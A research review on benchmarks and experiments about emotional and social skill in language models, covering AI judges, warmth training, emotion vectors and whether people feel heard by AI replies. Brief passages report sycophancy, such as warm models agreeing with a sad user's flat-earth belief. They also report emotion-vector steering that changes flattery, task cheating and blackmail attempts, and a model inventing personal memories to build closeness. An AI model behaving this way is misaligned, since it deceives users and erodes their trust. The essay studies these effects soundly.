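The raters in these studies were outsiders, and an outsider may like a reply that would have annoyed the person receiving it. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) used the judgements of the people who had the conversations. Eleven Americans had 200 conversations with language models about assigned topics, such as money, friends or politics. They recorded their feelings during each conversation, and afterwards marked what the model had done at each turn and what they would have preferred. They also wrote the reply they would have liked, and compared it with the model's original reply and a revised one.

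Eleven newer models then read the conversations one turn at a time and tried to predict these judgements. AttuneBench therefore mostly tests whether a model can tell what a particular person wants and, to a lesser extent, whether the model can provide it.

Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting which of two replies a participant preferred, but it was right only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For five of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model's ranking of the replies correlated slightly negatively with the participants' own, on average. A model might also score higher by guessing which reply the participant wrote, since people may well prefer their own words.

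A model's performance on one of these tasks was a weak predictor of its performance on another. Opus 4.7 came last on yes-or-no questions about how participants wanted the model to behave, with 77%, while Mistral Large came first with 83%. Lubrano and colleagues conclude that emotionally intelligent behaviour consists of separable skills. But the differences between models were often small, and on one measure of emotion recognition they could have been due to chance.

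All eleven models were worse at tracking the feelings of participants who had mental health diagnoses. They averaged 0.20 for those participants and 0.31 for the others, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gave partial credit for naming a similar emotion. If this held generally, models would be least accurate with some of the people most likely to need support. But only five participants had a diagnosis, so the result could come from the way one or two of them described their feelings. Most models didn't score higher overall when given each participant's psychological profile.

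Lubrano and colleagues asked three other people to make the same predictions for seven of the conversations. The three people predicted preferences with 50% to 72% accuracy, and the best models averaged 67% on the same conversations. On the yes-or-no questions, the people scored 74% to 81%, much like the models. Seven conversations are too few to show whether people or models are better, but the results suggest that people also find it hard to predict what a stranger wants to hear.

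### What annotators complained about

*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected far more judgements. The researchers spent $132,400 hiring and training annotators, who cast 17,676 votes on 5,702 scenarios. In one scenario, Alex, who left a technology company to start a successful business, meets Jamie, a former colleague whose department is being reorganised. Jamie mentions he has been answering emails at two in the morning. Each model has to write Alex's private thoughts and then his next remark, in one to three sentences.

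Annotators compared pairs of responses, judged whether one was better or both were good or both poor, and explained why. GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the highest ratings of the 15 models, and their ratings were close. Wang and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and a Qwen model also wrote the scenarios. These connections didn't necessarily help Qwen3-Max, because the annotators didn't know which model had written which response, but an independent replication would be useful.

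Wang and colleagues conclude from the annotators' comments that models are much better at understanding social situations than at acting on them. Six of the ten most common topics concerned behaviour, such as whether the character calmed a conflict or settled a matter, and most comments on those six were critical.

The comments are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they first appear. Annotators may have written more about behaviour because they cared more about it, and their instructions told them to value an insight only if it led to better behaviour. The annotators were also mostly critical of the models' understanding. SimpleToM is better evidence for a gap between knowing and acting, because its questions measured the two separately and the facts of each story determined the correct answers.

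Rankings also changed with the type of situation. A model that did well in scenes between friends didn't necessarily do well in scenes between a boss and an employee, so someone choosing a model to train managers would learn more from its workplace scenes than from its overall rating.

### How far to trust AI judges

Human votes are expensive, so developers often use an AI model as the judge. The third version of EQ-Bench, for example, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compare models. Earlier research found mixed results on whether such judges agree with people, as Bavaresco (2025) describes.

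Wang and colleagues tested four AI judges on 152 pairs of responses labelled by three human experts. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max each matched the experts' label between 43% and 45% of the time, while individual human annotators matched it 84% of the time. Random guessing among the four possible labels would match 25% of the time, but a better baseline is to always choose the second response, which annotators preferred in 44% of all votes. If the 152 pairs were similar, a judge that did this would have done as well as the AI models.

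But the human figure of 84% may be too high. In the full set of votes, all three annotators agreed on 39% of the pairs and two of the three agreed on another 53%, so any two annotators agreed about 57% of the time (39% plus a third of 53%). The experts' labels may be easier to match because the experts checked one another's work. The AI judges still did worse than people, but perhaps by less than the 40 points in the headline comparison.

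AI judges seem to do better when experts spell out what to look for. Lv and colleagues gave theirs detailed criteria for one quality at a time, with examples of good and bad replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with three psychological experts was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5 scored slightly higher overall, at 0.67, but only 0.43 on whether replies sounded natural, where Gemini scored 0.57. They chose Gemini as their judge because its agreement was more even across the five qualities.

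Gemini was also a contestant. It wasn't told which replies were its own, and its ratings show no obvious favouritism. They placed Gemini third in Chinese and seventh in English, and ranked its English replies last for helping people regulate their emotions.

The order in which a judge reads two replies can affect the verdict more than their content does. RP-Bench, a community project on role-play, ran 168 comparisons twice with the order reversed, and 64% of the verdicts changed, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Lv and colleagues guarded against this by having Gemini judge every pair in both orders. RP-Bench's AI judges also ranked models quite differently from its 338 human voters, although people who volunteer to vote on role-play may have unusual tastes.

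AttuneBench shows that a model can write replies that an AI judge rates highly even if it predicts people's preferences poorly. The judge, Mistral Large, scored the replies that each model drafted, and these scores correlated only weakly (at most 0.25) with how well the models predicted participants' feelings and preferences. When three of the models had to write out their reasoning, the judge preferred their drafts, but the models became no better at predicting which replies participants preferred.

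Speech may be harder still for AI judges. *AEQ-Bench* (2026) reports that ratings from models that process audio match people's ratings on the broad quality of an empathetic spoken reply, but are unreliable on finer differences in how expressive the voice is.

### Warmth, length or usefulness?

If raters preferred longer replies regardless of quality, a model could get high ratings just by writing more. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that the longer response won only 51% of comparisons. This suggests little bias toward length, but all their models had to write short remarks, so length had little chance to influence the raters. Lv and colleagues instead penalized long replies. An English reply of more than 300 words had to be clearly better than a shorter one to tie with it.

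Warmth is harder to separate from skill. FACET's criteria favour replies that sound like a close friend and count against numbered lists, which put GPT-5 at a disadvantage. In English, GPT-5 came last for sounding natural and for matching the person's mood, but second for helping them regulate their emotions, where the judge looked for advice that fitted the problem. In one example for that skill, someone writes that their father needs risky heart surgery and the family is arguing about which hospital to use. A reply that only said how frightening this must be would sound warm, but the person also needs to know what to ask the surgeon.

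Huang and colleagues let their annotators give 10 points only to replies that took control of the conversation and conveyed charm, while a polite and sensible reply that kept the peace earned 5. This scale may suit an app where people try to impress each other, but it would be a strange way to judge a reply to the colleague who was passed over. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to mark down compromises that would make a character look weak. EQ-Bench's raters consider empathy, insight and whether the model challenges the user when it should. Its leaderboard also shows scores for warmth and for seeming human, but these don't count toward the rating.

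The benchmarks therefore measure different things under similar names, and a model could rightly rank first on one and last on another. Raters differ too. Prolific's *HUMAINE* collected 21,352 judgements of 27 models from more than 20,000 people. According to its Hugging Face page, their judgements differed more by age than by any other characteristic the researchers examined. The conversations weren't specifically about emotions, but there is no reason to think that a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old would want the same reply to bad news.

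### Rankings without people

An Elo rating only compares contestants with one another. Predicted results depend on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change them. First place can mean little when few models are listed. On LLM Stats' EQ-Bench list, Grok 4.1 Thinking led with 1586 points, but the only other model was Grok 4.1, with 1585.

For the same reason, a leaderboard can't show whether a model exceeds people unless replies written by people are also entered. Without them, the best model would get the same rating whether it was better than every therapist or worse than most teenagers. FACET, EQ-Bench 3 and SocialArena all produce ratings, but none of them includes a human contestant.

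| Benchmark | What models do | Whose judgement counts | People for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACET, replies | Write one reply to someone upset | Gemini 2.5 Pro | None |
| EQ-Bench 3 | Mostly reply to three fixed prompts | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None |
| SocialArena | Write a character's thoughts and next remark | At least three trained annotators | None |
| SI-Bench | Analyse and answer a real message | Three graduate students | One graduate student |
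| AttuneBench | Predict what a person felt and wanted | The person in the conversation | Three people, on seven conversations |

Researchers could fix this fairly cheaply by asking counsellors, mediators and ordinary people to reply to the same messages and mixing their replies with the models'. The raters would have to be people, because AI judges did poorly on SocialArena, and they shouldn't know who wrote each reply. If one model beat nearly all the counsellors, it would be superhuman at writing replies that those raters prefer. To find out whether it was also better at comforting people, researchers would have to have people talk to it and then ask them how they felt.

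## Do social scores rise and fall separately from other scores across models?

Comparing models can help show whether social skill is a separate ability. If it is, some models should be good at mathematics and poor at social tasks, and others the reverse. Researchers look for such patterns by applying factor analysis or similar methods to models' test scores.

Correlations between test scores are harder to interpret for models than for people. Psychologists can recruit thousands of unrelated people, but often only a few dozen well-known models have scores on the same tests. The models are also related, because developers train them on much of the same text. Developers also intend each new model to beat the last one at nearly everything, which itself makes scores on different tests correlate.

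### How progress creates a correlation

Suppose eight models from two generations take a maths test and a social test, with these invented scores.

| Model | Maths | Social |
|---|---|---|
| Old A | 20 | 30 |
| Old B | 20 | 40 |
| Old C | 30 | 30 |
| Old D | 30 | 40 |
| New E | 70 | 80 |
| New F | 70 | 90 |
| New G | 80 | 80 |
| New H | 80 | 90 |

Across all eight models, maths and social scores correlate at 0.96, but only because the new models are better at both. Within either generation the correlation is zero, so knowing which of two new models is better at maths doesn't help predict which has the better social score. The overall correlation would be the same whether a single ability had improved or two teams of engineers had improved the two skills separately.

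### The first EQ-Bench

Samuel Paech released the first version of EQ-Bench in December 2023. It had 60 questions and no role-play. In each, a model read a short, tense dialogue and rated how strongly one character would feel each of four emotions. Paech chose the reference answers, scaled every set of four ratings to add up to 10, and took off points for each difference from the reference. In one example, the reference answer was 5 for dismissive, 4 for confident, 1 for offended and 0 for empathetic. Ratings of 3.5, 3.5, 3 and 0 differ from it by 4 points in total, so they score 6 out of 10.

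EQ-Bench scores correlated at 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. This is weaker evidence than it looks that emotional understanding in models is just general ability, because the 16 models with both scores ranged from 27% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, to GPT-4's 86%. Comparing models of similar overall quality is more informative, and their scores on the two tests matched less closely. Llama 2 70B and Claude 2 had almost the same EQ-Bench score (51.6 and 52.1), although Claude 2 scored far higher on MMLU (78.5% to 63%).

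EQ-Bench correlated only weakly with SECEU, an earlier test of emotional understanding with a similar format. Paech attributes this to problems with SECEU, which used the average of people's answers as its answer key and rated some very weak models above the human average. He may well be right, but he also listed agreement with standard general benchmarks among the features of a good test. If researchers prefer emotional tests that agree with general benchmarks, they will find that emotional and general ability are correlated.

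### One dimension, but hardly any social tests

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a general factor in a much larger set of scores, using principal component analysis, which is related to factor analysis. It finds the weighted combination of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then the best second combination that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component captured about half the variation, and every test had a positive weight in it.

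The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and the hardest maths. The five highest scorers were all Claude models and the five lowest were from OpenAI, which explains the "Claudiness" in the title.

Epoch AI separately compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation between rankings was 0.79 for two tests in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. A model's rank in maths therefore predicts its rank in programming almost as well as it predicts its rank on another maths test. Epoch AI warns that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks that include models with a wide range of release dates. One benchmark included models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in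 the same order.

These analyses provide very little evidence about social skill because they barely measure it. The twelve tests with the most weight in the first component mostly cover science, programming, maths, puzzles and games, and none is mainly a test of dealing with people. Epoch AI's categories for the rankings were maths, coding, reasoning and "other".

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried to remove the effect of progress over time. In 19 models with scores on five tests of knowledge, maths, programming and science, one component accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with 40% to 60% in typical studies of people. Krakauer then fitted a trend line to each test and kept only how far each model scored above or below the trend for its release date. One component still accounted for 77% of the variation in those differences. So models that were good for their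 time on one test were usually good for their time on the others, and mixing old and new models doesn't fully explain the correlation, as it did in the invented table.

Krakauer also found that the general component may be weakening. On four of the tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to build models specially for reasoning. This would fit growing specialisation, but four models are too few to establish it, since with so few the general component has to account for at least a third of the variation even if the tests are unrelated.

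Model size could explain much of the correlation between scores that remains after accounting for release dates, since companies release large and small models at the same time. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) ran an ordinary factor analysis on the scores of 4,395 models on 19 language and reasoning tasks. It found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, and Kearns concludes that it is mostly a proxy for size. A different analysis that included size and let scores level off at the top and bottom of the scale found two large factors instead, accounting for 41% and 36%.

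But Kearns also ran a version that let scores level off and left size out, and it divided the dominant factor in nearly the same way, 41% and 37%. Including size may therefore not be what caused the split. The single factor may have appeared partly because the ordinary method fits straight lines to curved relationships.

Two of the 19 tasks come close to testing social understanding. In one, a model identifies which of two sentences is sarcastic, and in the other, it picks the funniest alteration of a well-known name. Both were strongly related to the second large factor, as was judging what caused an event and, less strongly, logical deduction. Sarcasm and humour therefore didn't form their own factor, but two tasks are hardly enough to reveal one.

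### One ability, or many that developers pay for?

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same pattern of benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one.

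A developer could therefore build a brilliant scientific assistant with poor social skills in the contingent world, but not in the deep one.

Epoch AI sees the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on models that write software and those models weren't exceptional at advanced maths. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, which suggests the same thing, although they might do so even if the training also improved other skills.

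Comparisons of models from the same generation suggest that social skill can lag behind reasoning. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on the Sentient Benchmark, in which a model tries to comfort a simulated user. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 62.7, while a version of GPT-4o from about the same time scored 79.9. Lv and colleagues found a similar split in GPT-5, which was good at answering questions about emotions but poor at replying to people who were upset. But in simulated small talk, o3 scored slightly higher than GPT-4o (83.0 to 80.9). o3's low score at comforting people, like GPT-5's poor replies, could reflect a habit of offering solutions.

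### Training models to be warmer

Comparing finished models can't show what caused a difference in their scores, because the models differ in too many ways. Training a model on one skill and measuring what else changes is a more direct test of whether that skill is separate.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models, ranging from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, to sound warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations in a friendlier, more sympathetic tone without changing their content. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies and compared it with its original version.

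The warm models' error rate on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The range given in the paper's abstract, 10 to 30 points, is well above this average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In one example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

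However, the warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and on school maths problems, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The training seems to have changed how the models used their knowledge more than the knowledge itself. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt tone. These models were about as accurate as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth lowered the warm models' accuracy, rather than retraining itself.

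Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that a model trained on warm replies should be compared with one trained on the original replies, which have no special tone. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, on plain and warm versions of them. The table averages the results for the three models.

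| Test | Before training | After plain training | After warm training |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 68% | 55% | 60% |
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Trivia | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medical exam questions | 64% | 59% | 59% |
| Replies to mental-health questions (empathy score) | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

Plain training lowered scores on all four tests of knowledge and reasoning at least as much as warm training did, but only warm training raised the empathy score. If these results hold more widely, developers can make a model sound more empathetic without harming its knowledge and reasoning more than plain retraining would.

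It isn't clear why the cold and plain comparisons disagree. One possibility is that the plain replies came from an old version of ChatGPT, and training a newer model to imitate an older one could make it worse whatever the tone. In the earlier study, GPT-4o rewrote both the warm and the cold replies. Shi and colleagues also used almost ten times as many conversations, and none of their models was larger than Ibrahim and colleagues' smallest.

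Shi and colleagues also did not rule out that warmth makes models agree with users too readily. On their test of this, the three models resisted the user's view only 4% to 6% of the time before any training, so they had little room to get worse.

Their own results also suggest that indiscriminate warmth makes models less honest. They trained some models to use a tone suited to the topic, such as direct for maths and warm for emotional support, and others to be warm about everything. They then tested whether the models would contradict their stated beliefs under pressure. Across two sets of experiments on three models each, the models trained to be warm about everything were less honest in all six comparisons. Warmth by itself is also not much of a social skill, since a tactful friend can comfort someone who is sad and still tell them that the Earth is round.

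### Rewarding empathy

Wang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model small enough to run on a good home computer, on the results of whole conversations instead of on examples of good replies. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely.

Another model, DeepSeek-V3, simulated a user with a personality, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, it estimated how the user would feel and updated a mood score between 0 and 100. The final score became the reward. The researchers wrote 500 scenarios, on topics such as academic stress and quarrels.

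The small model's score on the Sentient Benchmark rose from 13.3 to 79.2, while its other abilities hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more capable model overall, scored 82.4.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Comforting a simulated user | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Small talk with a simulated user | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| Maths | 77.8 | 76.6 |
| Programming | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| Following instructions | 70.4 | 68.6 |

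This is the clearest evidence so far that developers can train one social skill in a model without changing its reasoning. It also shows that a model with modest general ability can get a high social score, which would be surprising if a single underlying ability determined all scores.

But the trained model may have learned what works on DeepSeek-V3 rather than on people. DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user in both training and the test, and the gains shrank as conditions moved away from those of training. At small talk, the trained model scored 62.1, still far behind Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.3. Its score for comforting people fell from 79.2 to 59.6 when the simulated user was more reserved and less willing to accept suggestions.

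General reasoning also seems to have helped. The version that scored 79.2 wrote out its thoughts before each reply, while a version trained the same way without this step scored 61.7. With a different training algorithm, the gap was smaller (72.0 versus 68.3). Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that annotators preferred replies written without prior analysis. The results may differ because training taught Wang, Ma and colleagues' model which kinds of analysis lead to good replies, whereas Huang and colleagues only asked for an analysis.

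Maths and programming tests can also miss side effects. In a preliminary experiment, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model from the same Qwen family for empathy. The model became more empathetic, but also worse at recalling facts and less honest about what it believed. They trained only one model, once, so some of these changes could be due to chance. Wang, Ma and colleagues' general tests didn't cover factual recall or honesty, so the two experiments don't contradict each other.

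None of these experiments tests whether training in reasoning improves social skill. Comparing OpenAI's o3 with GPT-4o suggests that training for reasoning doesn't automatically make a model better at comforting people, but the two models differ in other ways too. A proper test would train copies of one model only on maths and programming, then check whether they became better at handling people. If they did, and training in empathy didn't change maths ability, social skill would depend on general reasoning without being the same thing.

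### Emotion concepts inside a model

Scores can't show whether a model uses separate internal processes for emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for these processes directly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories about each of 171 emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate", then recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories and averaged that activity for each emotion. Subtracting the average for all the emotions left a pattern characteristic of each one, which they call an emotion vector.

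The vectors respond to meaning, not just to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, their activity changed as the stated dose rose from safe to dangerous, although the rest of the sentence stayed the same. A message about a dog's death activated the sadness vector without using the word "sad".

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether changing the vectors' activity affected the model's behaviour. They had the model choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings. Strengthening the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. The vectors also affected how often the model flattered users, cheated on tasks or attempted blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they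 don't imply the model feels anything.

The findings show that the model has specific representations of emotions and that they influence what it does. They don't show that it has separate machinery for emotions that could fail while the rest kept working. Sofroniew and colleagues say the same method could find patterns for many other concepts, such as hunger, and that emotions have no special status among them. A model might well have distinct patterns for "angry" and "triangle" and process both in the same way.

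Researchers could use the emotion vectors to run an experiment much like the studies of brain injuries. They could suppress the vectors and check whether the model became worse at judging how people feel while remaining just as good at maths. As with people, they would also need to find the opposite case, where the model became worse at maths but judged feelings just as well.

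## Experiments on whether people feel understood, close or helped

Suppose the colleague who missed out on promotion tells an AI model about it. The reply may be accurate, meaning that it identifies her feelings correctly. It may make her feel understood. It may also help her later, for example to sleep better that week or handle Monday's meeting well. A reply can do any of these without the others. Experiments comparing AI with people mostly measure whether participants feel understood, because researchers can ask them as soon as they finish reading.

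### Feeling heard

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a complicated situation in their lives and rate how strongly they felt each of six emotions. Either another online participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat then wrote a reply of similar length and guessed the six ratings. When the participants came back to read their replies, the researchers labeled each one as written by a person or by Bing Chat, independently of who had written it, so many labels were false.

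This design separates the effect of the words from the effect of the supposed author. cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics course, analyzes the data from 455 participants, who answered on 1-to-7 scales.

| | Felt heard | Found the reply accurate | Felt connected to the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat wrote it | 5.74 | 5.92 | 4.71 |
| A person wrote it | 5.17 | 5.24 | 4.07 |
| Label said AI | 5.13 | 5.44 | 3.94 |
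| Label said person | 5.81 | 5.75 | 4.88 |

Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, by 0.57 points (about 0.4 standard deviations). Labeling a reply as AI made people feel less heard by 0.68 points (about 0.5 standard deviations), whether a human or the AI had written it. People who knowingly read an AI reply therefore felt about as heard as people who knowingly read a human one. A USC press release (2024) about the experiment describes the two effects as essentially cancelling out. It also says the human writers had no training, so the result compares Bing Chat with ordinary strangers.

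### Feeling understood and being understood

Bing Chat was also better than the human writers at guessing what people felt. One mother, for example, was torn over whether to send her son to live with his father. She rated her happiness, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust at 2, 7, 5, 5, 4 and 3. Bing Chat guessed 1, 6, 5, 4, 2 and 3, an average error of 0.83 points ((1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 0) ÷ 6).

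The AI led on both accuracy and felt understanding here, but its accuracy may not be why people felt understood. People rated the replies as less accurate when they were labelled as coming from AI (5.44 against 5.75), although the label did not change the text. How accurately people feel understood evidently depends partly on who they think wrote the reply.

A reply can also sound understanding by using phrases that suit nearly everyone with a problem. Of ten Bing Chat replies that cjleelab prints, eight begin by remarking how difficult, stressful or frustrating the situation sounds, and seven tell the person what they deserve, such as happiness or peace. The replies do mention details of each person's story, but each participant read only one reply and so couldn't notice the formula. If a friend answered every problem this way, the replies would probably start to sound hollow within a month.

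Someone can also read a person correctly without making her feel heard. The colleague's brother may know that she is more angry than sad, but if he tells her that her bosses are idiots and changes the subject, she might well feel more heard by a stranger who spends three sentences saying how painful it must be.

Yin and colleagues suggest that the AI did well because it offered emotional support and held back on practical suggestions, but this explains only a little of the result. The emotional support that other raters saw in a reply accounted for about 3% of the variation in how heard people felt, and the amount of practical advice had almost no correlation with it (−0.02).

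### Crisis-line volunteers

Untrained strangers are a low standard. The third of four experiments in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) used a higher one, comparing GPT-4 with five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. Both wrote replies to short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, and 247 people rated the replies for compassion on a five-point scale.

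The 126 raters who didn't know who had written each reply scored GPT-4's replies higher by 0.83 points, and the 121 who saw correct labels scored them higher by 0.38. Raters judged GPT-4's reply to be the better one 74% of the time without labels and 62% with them. GPT-4's lead was bigger for bad experiences than for good ones.

It is less clear that GPT-4 outperformed experts at the work they train for. Crisis-line volunteers train to take phone calls, in which they can ask questions, listen to the caller's voice and adjust their approach. Writing one reply to a stranger's paragraph uses little of that training. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also compared the volunteers with five online workers, picked as the most compassionate of ten, and raters found the two groups about equally compassionate. The study included only five volunteers, so adding more raters would make the comparison with those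 five more precise but wouldn't show how GPT-4 compares with other crisis workers.

In the fourth experiment, 58 people rated how understanding, validating and caring the replies were, and GPT-4 scored highest on all three. But the questions partly concern visible features of the text, such as paraphrases of the story, requests for more detail and exclamations. A model that includes these every time will score well whether or not it has detected anything unusual about the person.

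A better-known comparison, with doctors, has a similar weakness. Medical professionals compared ChatGPT's and doctors' answers to questions on a Reddit forum, and preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of 585 cases. Ovsyannikova and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's answers were much longer. The doctors were presumably fitting in replies to strangers around their paid work. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* attributes such results to healthcare systems that leave doctors overworked and short of time. If so, the results show that AI does better than tired doctors in a hurry. That matters to patients, since those are often the doctors available, but it doesn't show how well doctors can comfort someone when they have time.

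### Letting people choose

The raters in those experiments were judging replies to someone else. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, moved closer to real life by letting participants choose between replies truthfully labelled as coming from a person or an AI. In three studies, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as a father's sudden death. In the fourth, they described situations from their own lives.

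Participants chose a person between 57% and 62% of the time, but felt more heard when they read replies from AI. The AI's lead depended a good deal on the replies it was compared with. The table covers the three studies that measured feeling heard separately, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Human writers | Situation | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Five undergraduate research assistants | Imagined | 0.84 |
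| Selected online workers and crisis volunteers | Imagined | 0.21 |
| Online strangers, one for each participant | Participant's own | 0.26 |

The second row reuses the replies that Ovsyannikova and colleagues collected. In their experiment, GPT-4's lead over the crisis volunteers was nearly 10% of the rating scale's range when the replies were labeled. Wenger and colleagues' participants imagined that the replies were meant for them, and the lead over volunteers and selected workers was about 3.5%. Onlookers may be more impressed by AI empathy than the people who receive it, though the two experiments also differed in their questions and kinds of participants.

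Wenger and colleagues think the AI's lead shrank between the first and second rows because the human replies were better in the second. That is probably part of the reason, but the AI replies in the second row also came from an older model, GPT-4 instead of GPT-4o.

In the last study, people read AI replies only to problems they had been willing to take to an AI, which makes the ratings harder to interpret. If they saved their most painful problems for a person, the human writers had the harder job. AI had no reliable advantage over good human writers in how authentic its replies felt or how connected people felt to the writer.

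### Closeness

Feeling close to someone usually takes more than one good reply. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) tested closeness using a procedure in which two strangers take turns answering questions about themselves. The 492 participants, all students at German universities, spent about 15 minutes answering either small-talk questions or personal ones, such as what their most treasured memory was. After each answer, they read their partner's. They then showed how close they felt by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from separate to almost completely overlapping.

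Participants read answers written in advance instead of talking with a live partner. Six students wrote the human partners' answers, and PaLM 2, a Google model, wrote the AI partners' answers in the role of six invented students. When participants believed that their partner was a person, they felt closer to the AI partners than to the human ones after personal questions (4.48 versus 3.85, or about 0.36 standard deviations). After small talk, they felt closer to the human partners (4.33 versus 3.82), but that difference could be due to chance.

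The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that the AI could give more personal answers because doing so carried no risk for it, while a person who confides in a stranger risks embarrassment.

But the personal experiences PaLM 2 described had never happened. An AI that admits to being one has no childhood memories to share, so it couldn't honestly create closeness this way. The experiment also left out most of what makes someone good company, because neither kind of partner could react to what the participant wrote.

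Other participants believed that their partner was an AI, whether or not it was. They felt less close (3.72 versus 4.17) and wrote shorter answers (182 words versus 198). When partners were labelled as AI, the AI's lead almost disappeared, and both kinds of partner averaged about 3.7 for closeness. The paper's full title says that AI outperforms people "only when labelled as human", which is too strong, because the label's effect on the AI's lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). Such a pattern could easily appear by chance in a sample of this size.

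### What the AI label changes

People seem to value empathy less whenever they think AI was involved. Rubin, Perry and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants, in which AI wrote the replies and only the stated author varied. People rated the same messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written them. Their ratings fell if they suspected that the supposed person had used AI. According to ScienceBlog, participants were willing to wait days or even weeks for a human response rather than get an AI one immediately.

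Saying that AI helped with medical advice may reduce the advice's perceived empathy about as much as saying that AI produced all of it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated medical advice labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with an AI. The doctor label raised empathy ratings by 0.27 standard deviations compared with the AI label and by 0.26 compared with the combined label.

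One interpretation is that the label exposes a limit on AI's social skill. The colleague learns from a kind message that somebody has thought about her and cares how she is, which may comfort her more than the wording does. If a model doesn't care about her, it can't truthfully say that it does. Rubin and colleagues' results fit this interpretation, because the label effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. A related argument is that empathy is valuable partly because it takes effort. Wenger and colleagues found that people felt more heard when they saw more effort in a reply. However, they saw more effort in the AI's replies than in the human ones, which suggests that they were judging effort by the text and not by how hard the writer had worked.

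The other interpretation is that people care who is speaking. Many people would rather get a clumsy condolence card from their brother than a beautiful one from a stranger, even though the stranger's is better written. The results of Yin and colleagues support this view. The penalty for an AI label was as large for human replies as for AI ones, so the way AI writes can't explain it. USC also reports that people who felt positively about AI penalised it less, so the penalty might shrink as people get used to AI.

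The second interpretation better describes AI's ability to write comforting replies, since the label lowers ratings of identical words. But if social skill means what someone achieves in real interaction, the preference still matters, because the same words achieve less when an AI is honest about what it is. An AI that passes itself off as a person avoids this penalty, so anyone who wants to exploit people's trust has a reason to hide that it is an AI.

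The penalty doesn't apply to everything an AI writes. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment on more than 1,500 Americans in which policy arguments were just as persuasive when labeled as AI-generated. People may care more about who is comforting them than about who is trying to persuade them. But this doesn't easily explain why the AI label also made advice seem less reliable in the medical experiment.

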